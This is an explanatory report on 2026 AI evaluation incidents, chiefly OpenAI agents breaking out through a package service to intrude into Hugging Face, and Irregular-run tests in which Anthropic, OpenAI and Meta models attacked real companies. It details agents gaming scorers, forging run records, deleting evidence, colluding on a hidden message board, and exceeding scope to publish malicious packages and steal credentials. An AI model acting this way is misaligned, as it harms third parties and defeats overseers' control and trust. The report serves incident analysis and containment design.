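# Security and access-control failures in AI development, and who is responsible for the incidents

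## What are a test sandbox, an access control and an AI incident?

Companies that build large AI models test how well those models can break into computers, usually before releasing them. A model's developer, or lab, is the organisation that trains it and decides how to run it. The evaluator is whoever builds or runs a test of the model, which may be the developer, a contractor or a government institute. The evaluator connects the model to tools, such as a command line, making it an agent that can act over many steps without a person directing each one. A cyber evaluation measures how well an agent finds and exploits security weaknesses. Because the agent needs something to attack, evaluators run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything outside the test.

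Access controls are the rules and credentials (passwords, keys, tokens) that determine which person or program may reach which system. They are older and more general than sandboxes. Every sandbox depends on them, because an agent with no internet connection of its own may still be able to log in to a service that has one.

"AI incident" is the loosest of the three terms. Here it means an event in which an AI system's actions, or a failure of the controls around the system, cause harm or cross a boundary that its operators meant to enforce. An incident does not have to cause harm. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, declared an incident after agents under test acted against real people and organisations, although AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting real-world harm. An incident can also be both a security problem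 and a model-behaviour problem, as when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 while trying to pass a test. OpenAI's technical report concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident.

### One test run, from prompt to score

Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Cybench* (2024), an early set of 40 such tasks, already had the standard parts: a task description, a container for the agent, separate servers to attack and a program that checks the answer. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a test system whose runs are simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

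A run starts with a prompt. DeepRed's prompt contains an instruction to act as a security specialist on an authorised penetration test (a break-in the owner has agreed to), the target's network address and the format of the flag. The prompt is also the natural place to state the scope, meaning the systems the agent may act on. Not every prompt states it, and an instruction to stay within the scope does not prevent the agent from leaving it.

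The model usually sits outside the sandbox, on its developer's servers. A controlling program passes the model's commands in and carries the results back. Inspect, AISI's widely used evaluation software, works this way, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* counts the separation as a security feature because commands can only come from outside. But this link between the model and the sandbox is also the first place where a run touches the outside world. AISI notes that a future agent might attack the controlling program through the text it sends back. Where the agent software runs inside the container, the container needs a network connection to call the model. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that its container kept the answer files out of reach but left the network open for the model call, with a line in the prompt telling the agent not to use it for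 anything else.

DeepRed then boots a clean copy of the machine the agent will attack from. This is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own kernel (the core of an operating system). Many evaluators instead use containers, which are lighter but share the host computer's kernel. A flaw in that kernel can let an agent escape from the container to the host, and from there to whatever the host can reach. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose virtual machines partly for this reason.

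The target is a second machine on a private network. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark at the centre of the OpenAI case, contains 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities. Each target holds a freshly generated flag, which the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. The target must be isolated too, because the agent's goal is to take it over, and a successful agent can reach anything the target can. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of the same family, gives the target no external connection.

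Agents also need material from outside their environment, mostly software packages, so even a sealed environment is not completely sealed. DeepRed offers a web search, with the flag and known solutions filtered out of the results. ExploitGym sends all outbound traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that allows connections to a short list of destinations, such as the public Python package registry, and blocks the rest. In CyberBinGym, the proxy is the only machine with an outside connection. OpenAI's research environment used internal copies of the package registries and, for some workloads, a cache of web pages. All these services connect to both the agent's environment and the outside network. If one of them has a flaw, or a function that its operators overlooked, the agent can gain outbound access without having an internet connection of its own.

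AISI's guidance rates isolation separately for the tools an agent may use, the host machine and the network. This makes sense because strong isolation in one does not make up for weak isolation in another. For example, an agent in a secure virtual machine can still reach the internet if someone left the connection on.

While the agent works, the system logs its commands, the outputs and the tool calls. The log can help prevent an incident only if a person or a monitoring program reads it in time. When the run ends, the scorer compares the submitted flag with the real one. In ExploitGym, a second AI model also reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. Many captured flags failed this check. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but earned credit for only 120, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and earned credit for 157. Wang and colleagues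 reasonably treat the use of other vulnerabilities as a sign of skill, since the agents had found other real flaws in the target. But an evaluator who sees such numbers should expect agents to take unintended routes. When such a route goes through the test environment itself, it becomes reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Wijayadi and colleagues checked their runs by hand for reward hacking.

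Finally, DeepRed restores the attacking machine to a clean snapshot and resets the target, which wipes files, command history and any credentials the agent created. This kind of reset does not clear a shared service that stays up between runs, so an agent may find what an earlier one left there.

### Access control, with an example

Suppose ten test runs need packages from one internal server. Each run presents a token, which the server uses to establish that the request comes from the account "reader". This check is called authentication. The server then checks what "reader" is allowed to do, which is called authorisation. In this case, the account can download packages but can't upload files or create accounts.

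Now suppose that the operators gave all ten runs the same token, and that someone left uploading switched on. The token is a shared credential, and the upload setting is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system less protected than its operators believe. Run 3 can now leave a file for run 7 to collect. The server's log lists both runs only as "reader", and the operators cannot cut off run 3 without cutting off the other nine. Under least privilege, the practice of giving each person or program only the access its task needs, each run would have its own token, which would allow only downloads and expire when the run ends.

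Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* takes the idea further by explaining that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whoever or whatever tries to take it. The article also describes a subtler failure in a product that let its agent contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic's address. The network control worked as designed, but its designers had treated the list only as a set of destinations and overlooked that approving an address also allowed every function available there.

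### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Released models come with classifiers, monitors and instructions that block or flag dangerous actions. A cyber evaluation that leaves these safeguards on mostly measures the safeguards. Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. With OpenAI's safety filters off, GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks. With the filters on and the default prompt, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, in 88.2% of cases before the agent had made any tool calls. A developer who saw only the second result would not know what the model could do for someone who bypassed the filters, or how strong the filters had to be.

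Developers let approved testers test models without guardrails, which Anthropic describes as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. In the September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon professor who heads the security company Gray Swan AI, says the recent escapes happened in capability tests with the guardrails off, not in safety tests.

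Refusals that a model learned in training remain in a capability test, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks in ExploitGym, but training is weak protection. Anthropic's article on containment says that training, prompts and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, whereas the environment limits what it is able to do. A released product has both kinds of protection. A capability test removes much of the first kind and asks the agent, often thousands of times, to be persistent and inventive about getting into systems. Safety therefore depends mostly on the sandbox. After Anthropic's own models reached real companies during tests, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called testing without safeguards safe only with proper containment. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) conceded that the company had largely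 relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

A capability test can still be monitored. Although a filter that stops the agent from writing an exploit ruins the measurement, a monitor that stops it from contacting a third party's server does not. Anthropic has since built such a monitor for its own evaluations.

### Three ways for a boundary to fail

An agent can break out of a sandbox by exploiting a weakness in the software that enforces it. In the OpenAI case, the agents exploited a zero-day, a weakness that the software's maker did not yet know about. An agent can also leave through an open route, a connection that the operators believe they have closed. Or it can misuse access that the evaluator deliberately granted. AISI, for example, had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it stresses that none of them escaped the sandbox.

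These cases involve two other parties besides the developer and the evaluator. One is the software supplier, which makes a program the test relies on. For example, JFrog makes Artifactory, the package service that OpenAI ran. The other is an outside organisation, which owns a system that has no part in the test.

| Case (2026) | Developer | Evaluator | How the boundary failed | Outside parties affected |
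|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Break-out through a zero-day in Artifactory | Hugging Face; users of other online services |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the evaluation company Irregular | Open route to the internet that neither company knew about | Three organisations in the first report |
| AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Misuse of internet access that AISI had granted | Users of the code-sharing site GitHub, among others |

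Each case needs a different remedy. Nobody can repair an unknown weakness, so protection against a zero-day has to come from another barrier behind the one that fails. Checking the connections before the run would probably have revealed an open route. A decision to grant access can become outdated. AISI says that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

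Real cases don't always fit neatly into the table's categories. Before OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, they had misused access they were granted by leaving each other notes on the package service with a shared credential. Leaving a sandbox is also a different event from entering someone else's system. An open route explains how an agent reached the internet, but not why it then attacked a company it found there.

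### Four meanings of "responsible"

An evaluator might leave a connection open, and an agent might use it to break into a company's server that has a weak password. Asking who is responsible then means asking at least four separate questions.

One question about responsibility is what caused the incident. The agent's commands caused the break-in, but so did the open connection, the developer's training of the model and, in a looser sense, the weak password. A person or company can help cause an incident without doing anything wrong, as when a supplier's product contains a flaw that no reasonable effort would have found.

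Blame also requires that someone fell short of what they ought to have done, given what they knew or could have found out. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can deserve blame at all.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face punishment. It only partly overlaps with blame, because the law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was not their fault and imposes no liability for much blameworthy conduct.

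Responsibility can also mean having to answer for what happened by explaining it, telling the people affected and putting things right. This duty can fall on someone who did little to cause the harm, as it does on a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window. Company statements are often about this duty, but are easy to mistake for admissions of fault or legal liability. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and in the same sentence that many factors had contributed. It was taking on the work of repair without accepting all the fault, and it did not address legal liability.

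## How did a test at OpenAI become an intrusion at Hugging Face?

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems that serve its users. These agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they reached it through the service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's agents had been misusing that service since the spring.

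Two accounts provide most of the detail. OpenAI's technical report traces events from April to July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the week from 7 to 13 July. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and a copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI is almost the only source for events before 7 July or after 13 July.

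### Notes in the package service

The package service, JFrog's Artifactory, had internet access because it needed to contact public registries. Any agent that could get Artifactory to fetch an address of the agent's choosing could therefore reach the internet through it.

An agent in a training run tried this on 8 May. Its task was to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. The attempt failed, but the agent did write a file to the package service. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found notes like this one and added their own, using the service as a message board.

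The agents could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given many workloads (training or evaluation jobs) the same credential for fetching packages, and that credential also let them write files. The files were not isolated by run, so one run could read what another had written.

On 26 May, agents first reached the internet through the service by using a weakness in it and, in part, information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused a second service, the web cache. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed online, used them to create a repository, and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. But by the end of May, agents had already used the main methods of that intrusion, which were passing requests to the outside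 through a supporting service and using credentials that strangers had left in public.

### ExploitGym and the June takeover

The first agents to take full control of the package service were working on ExploitGym. The programmer Simon Willison explained in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that academics in the United States and Germany built this benchmark, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback and helped to run it. In each task, an agent receives a known vulnerability and must produce a working attack. According to METR, the instructions in OpenAI's runs told the agent to use only that vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

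Some of the vulnerabilities cannot support such an attack, so some tasks have no legitimate solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model at OpenAI. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a zero-day in how the package service handled credentials, which let them turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. They created two administrator accounts, installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on the service, and ran commands there until 4 July. The agents could exploit the flaw only because they already had a credential that the service accepted. Once one agent succeeded, the others could use the same access, because they all posted commands, results and new credentials on the board.

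The traffic grew so heavy that the service went down late on 4 July. OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised account activity the next day, replaced the service with a clean copy, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The repairs dealt with the flaw the agents had used, but many simultaneous runs still shared a service that could reach the internet.

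### A new message board and 1,200 agents

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking page through the rebuilt service. OpenAI attributes the renewed access to a separate zero-day in Artifactory.

OpenAI was by then launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with enough budget to run for days. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the later attack to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cyber classifiers were switched off for the test.

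OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but agents could see traces of other agents' package downloads in the service. Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help by creating a folder named with its message. Creating the folder required no more permission than installing packages, so withdrawing the shared credential had not separated the runs. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

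PHASEONE10841 soon handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent began to distribute work. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Agents also developed rules for shared equipment, such as posting "HOLD" to keep others from changing something, and some set up personal mailboxes. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically.

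More surprisingly, some agents ran experiments that could easily ruin their own scores, because the results might help other agents. A few looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to volunteer for such experiments.

The coordination sometimes broke down. One agent complained that somebody had overwritten its files despite a HOLD. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. METR could not establish how much of the collaboration helped the agents and how much distracted them. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, so the message counts are more reliable than the descriptions of teams and leaders.

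### What the agents were looking for

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could compute the flag for any task without attacking the target. According to METR, submitting that flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI had left out the published benchmark's check for the intended vulnerability. The agents did not know the check was missing. They had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a judge would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using that vulnerability.

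Hundreds of agents therefore tried to deceive a judge that did not exist. They built easier versions of their targets to swap in, looked for ways to interfere with the scoring, and tried to falsify the records of their own runs. METR found forged entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small tests in which the recorded command differed from the one that had run.

On 8 July, agents began trying to fetch material about their tasks from Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 found a dataset there containing another AI model's recorded attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Only approved users could open the dataset, so on 9 July the agent asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

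OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents hoped to gain. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online, and says they inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Willison had described the motive the same way in July, the day after OpenAI's first announcement. METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible and had no use for a solution.

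The agents' choice of targets is consistent with both OpenAI's explanation and METR's, because recorded runs could reveal both solutions and scoring rules. But METR's better explains why agents that already had their flags kept going, and METR supports it with quotations from their reasoning. These quotations are good evidence but not proof, because a chain of thought may leave out part of what drives an action. OpenAI's explanation fits the earliest requests, on 8 July, when agents asked the board for public material about their evaluation exercises. In any case, the agents had found no general way past the scorer by 13 July.

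### From exposed credentials to production servers

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent instead went through the package service, which OpenAI had deliberately left within the agents' reach and which those controls did not cover.

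The agents also looked for somewhere outside OpenAI to run programs. They found a CyberGym application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without requiring a login. They took control of the customer's container the same day and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on the site and posted them on the board. All 14 allowed uploads. METR, which had not seen OpenAI's report, counts two working credentials in the same find, and neither source explains the difference. The users were responsible for the control that failed here, because they had left their credentials exposed. To Hugging Face, an agent with a valid credential looked like the account's owner.

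The break-in began early on 11 July. An agent uploaded a specially constructed dataset that, when processed, made Hugging Face's system return the contents of internal files, including production credentials. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the message board. METR found that the share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway.

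At about 16:00 UTC that day, agents used another weakness in the dataset system to run their own commands on a production worker, one of the servers that process uploaded datasets. They eventually ran code on 41 of these workers. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together. They did this mostly by collecting credentials on one system that gave them access to the next. They obtained keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network, code repositories and messaging platform. A server that processes strangers' files should not provide such quick access to all of these, so least privilege also appears to have been weak at Hugging Face.

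The agents used this access to copy private material. On 12 July they took a 16-megabyte archive of private benchmark data, encrypted it and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset. They also downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. That night they joined Hugging Face's internal network, and soon after they downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July an agent altered a private repository and opened a draft request to change the company's code. The request's description looked harmless, but METR calls it inaccurate. The proposed change never became part of Hugging Face's software.

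The attack lost momentum around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR could not identify the cause but suspects that some external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The intrusion as Hugging Face saw it

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that started with a malicious dataset and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company could not tell whether the agent used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. It had revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the incident to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their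 access tokens.

When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. The connection with OpenAI became known on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face about credentials they had found in their own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

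Hugging Face published a longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. An animated replay with the same title, published alongside it, counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. The daily count fell from 3,779 on 9 July to 1,135 on the 10th, then jumped to 7,677 on the 11th, the day the agents got into the production systems, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

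OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts agree on the main events. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the attacker spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. OpenAI dates the first leak of internal files to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and Hugging Face's record ends at 14:14 on 13 July, just under 58 hours later.

The accounts differ partly because the companies could see different things. Hugging Face describes "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models, while OpenAI and METR describe hundreds of agents in separate runs. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs on a code sandbox outside OpenAI, and many agents acted through the same few relays, so they would have looked like one attacker to Hugging Face. Its logs could not show the message board. The companies also differ on how the agents got in.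 Hugging Face's first disclosure lists two ways the dataset system could run an attacker's code. In OpenAI's account, the first weakness only revealed files, and the agents ran commands later.

Hugging Face was still assessing the effect on customers when it published its disclosure. OpenAI confirmed in its August report that agents had read some users' private data. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it checked that its published software was clean. A hidden change to a popular model or package could have spread the attack to many other organisations.

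### Other companies and their users

The agents used ordinary web services throughout the attack, and some of what they left there stayed public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September by a group of outside researchers, draws on material they found through a public link-shortening service. The agents had created almost a million links there to store and pass on pieces of code. The researchers decoded over 80,000 files of attack code and data, including Hugging Face credentials.

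Hugging Face told the researchers that it had revoked the credentials in July and that the material duplicated what its own investigators had found, but it had not known about this list of links, which had remained public for more than two months. The researchers say the traces also show agents searching Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation and trying to delete evidence of what they had done.

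| Outside party | What the agents did | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of Modal | Took over an application that required no login | Agents controlled the customer's container; Modal says that its own platform stayed secure |
| A user of a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Used a leaked credential to store attack files and stolen data from 9 to 13 July | OpenAI found no effect on the service beyond this user's account |
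| Hugging Face users | Used exposed credentials and copied private data | Loss of confidentiality for some private files and dataset rows |
| Parse, a startup | Tried to use its product in June, before the attack | Its team learned of this only in September, according to Swarm traces |
| JFrog | Found and exploited zero-days in the copy of Artifactory that OpenAI ran | JFrog had to repair its product |

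The flaws the agents found might also have affected other organisations running the same version of JFrog's Artifactory. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities, as Willison noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI does not say that agents exploited all eight during the incident.

### The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster

Agents attacked OpenAI's research systems during the same period. From 9 July they tried to replace a trusted program image in the package service with their own, so that a target would load it and give them control. They made the substitution using another zero-day, but OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded the false image. On 13 July agents exploited a further weakness to steal the key the package service uses to sign credentials, which let them issue themselves administrator credentials at will.

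The stolen key was still available after the agents that stole it had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the key material, along with code for using it, in a part of the package service that anyone in the environment could read without logging in. These agents restored administrator access within their own run. Resetting the sandboxes could not have removed the key material or the code.

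In a separate run on the same day, agents escaped from a container to the machine beneath it by adapting an existing exploit for a flaw in the Linux kernel. Unlike the zero-days, this flaw was already public, so OpenAI could have known about it. From that machine, the agents gained administrator access to the whole cluster. More than an hour before the escape, agents had used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 entries in the store where OpenAI kept passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Agents also created network gateways that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.

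OpenAI treats these events as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face and reports no effect on customer data or its products. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that had served as message boards. At 17:34 UTC on 19 July, when the agents already controlled the cluster, one agent developed a working exploit for its assigned challenge and captured the flag. Three minutes later, OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs.

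## How did tests described as offline reach real companies?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in the package service to get out of their sandbox. Other models reached real companies in 2026 without breaking out, because their machines had an internet connection that the testers did not know about. Anthropic was the first to report such cases. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched its test records and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, and OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

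All of these cases happened in tests from one contractor, Irregular. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular is a startup with offices in Israel and the United States that the top AI labs trust to evaluate their most advanced systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as thousands of simulated attacks, run on the new model and at least one other model for comparison. Results are usually due within two or three days.

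### An unchecked statement about the network

Anthropic's tests used an environment provided by Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Irregular's machines did have access.

Describing a machine as offline in a prompt does not disconnect it, so someone has to check that the description is true. Neither company did so before the tests, and Anthropic concedes that carefully validating every internet path would have helped expose the problem sooner.

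It is less clear why the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misconfiguration in one place and to a misunderstanding with its partner in another. Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access, since real attackers use the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that evaluations of this kind typically have internet access, and that the labs and Irregular were not fully aligned on testing procedures and safeguards.

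If the source is right, the connection may have been a normal feature of Irregular's environments, and the mistake was the labs' assumption that it was absent. That kind of mistake is harder to catch than a wrong setting, which an engineer can find by comparing the system with its specification. If two companies have different specifications in mind, each can check its own work and find nothing wrong. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but the first lesson Irregular lists is that it needs a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup. This suggests that miscommunication was at least part of the problem.

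The false statement also made it harder for an agent to recognise a real target. Cyber evaluations often include realistic details, so a convincing company website is not clear evidence that the company exists. An agent that believes it has no internet access has a further reason to treat any website it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic has since concluded that its models' reasoning was biased towards assuming that the websites were part of the exercise, but the prompt had suggested this.

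The four prompts Anthropic examined also did not list the systems Claude was allowed to attack or limit where it could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

### A fictional company with a real website

One of Irregular's scenarios tests whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in a production database. The agent has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company. They normally check that such a name does not belong to a real business or website, but this time the check missed a real domain, which Irregular says was not widely known.

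The instructions gave the agent the company's name and the internal network addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs, the agent stayed at those addresses. But sometimes an agent has trouble reaching its target and looks for another way in, and the company's website is a natural thing to try. A sealed network would have blocked the attempt, but Irregular's network let the agent reach the website of a real company with the same name as the target.

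It took both mistakes to send an agent to this company. Nobody would have had reason to notice the shared name if the network had been sealed. Even with a unique name, an agent on the internet might still have attacked someone, as one of Anthropic's incidents shows, but it would have had no reason to target this company.

Avoiding exact matches with real domain names is not enough to prevent this. In one run, a model went to a different site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials there. A name that is safe when the engineers choose it can also become unsafe a month later, because people register new domains all the time. Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run.

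Irregular says that the real company's site lacked several common security practices and that most leading models could exploit it easily. It concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. This is fair about capabilities but less convincing about behaviour, because the site's weak security doesn't explain why an agent tried to get in.

Several of Irregular's customers had models tested on this scenario, and models from more than one lab attacked the same small company's domain. The cases at different labs therefore came from one contractor's mistake, which recurred wherever a lab used the test.

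### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In each run, an agent worked alone on a capture-the-flag task with the usual safeguards off.

**The company behind the shared name.** In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked this company instead. It found that the real company was reachable and got in by exploiting weaknesses in the company's systems. It took application and infrastructure credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Unlike copying, deletion may leave the company without information it needs.

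Opus 4.7 recognised in every run that the company was real. In two runs it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise, and recognising that the company was real did not make it stop in any run. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into another fictional company. By its 30th action, it had reached the internet using credentials it found inside the exercise. It also found what appeared to be a company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the simulated company to install it.

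Anthropic is unsure whether the scenario's designers intended this solution but considers it plausible. In a sealed environment, the plan would have affected only simulated machines. But Claude could reach the real registry, where anyone could install what it published.

Publishing the package took Claude most of the session. A PyPI account required an email address, and the email providers Claude tried first required a phone number. Claude looked for a free number, then for money to pay for one, including cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It had settled on the plan within its first 70 actions and published the package around the 1,400th.

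Claude published three versions of the package, which was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In its July report, Anthropic identified one of them as a security company's scanner. It now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the package probably did not reach any ordinary developer's computer, and the harm was smaller than one might assume from the number of systems. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials while installing the package, and Claude used them to enter the vendor's live database.

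PyPI's security systems removed the package. The run ended only because the session timed out while Claude was preparing another malicious package. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had intervened.

This incident also began with a name that the exercise's designers did not control. Nobody had claimed the package's name, so Claude could claim it, whereas the fictional company's name in the first incident already belonged to someone.

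An internal research model could not reach its fictional target either, so it scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet for an alternative and broke into one company's application. It used basic techniques, such as reading credentials from an exposed debugging page and SQL injection (inserting database commands into an input that the application fails to check). The model found this company through its scan rather than through a shared name.

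For most of the run, the model treated the machines it reached as simulated. It then found that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. By then it had compromised the application and probed thousands of other systems.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, in records that its first search had missed. It took place in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this incident was no more severe than the others, but it has not yet studied it as closely.

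The January case predates the earliest incidents in Anthropic's first report, which were from April. It shows that at least one of Irregular's environments had an open connection about six months before either company realised it. The case also points to a flaw in the exercise unrelated to the network. If an agent cannot finish a task and has no working way to give up, continuing may lead it further from the intended target.

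Irregular attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario. That explanation fits the cases with the shared company name, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all three, while correcting the company name in one scenario would not have prevented the other two.

### The same problem at OpenAI, Meta and Google

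OpenAI (2026) reported its case on 4 August, six days after Irregular notified it. The circumstances closely resemble those of the Opus 4.7 incident. OpenAI's models were working on capture-the-flag tasks and had been told they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited what appeared to be a basic vulnerability in the real website. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way.

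OpenAI's statement does not say which model was responsible. It mentions GPT-5.6 Sol only in connection with a separate incident at AISI, but CyberScoop lists that model among those involved in Irregular's tests.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August and gave fewer details. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given one of Meta's models internet access. In the statement, which appears in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service in much the same way as other companies' models had. CNN's report, which Willison (2026) quotes, identifies the model as Muse Spark, and EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) specifies version 1.1. Meta's comparison with the earlier cases suggests that a shared name was involved,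 but Meta does not mention one in its statement.

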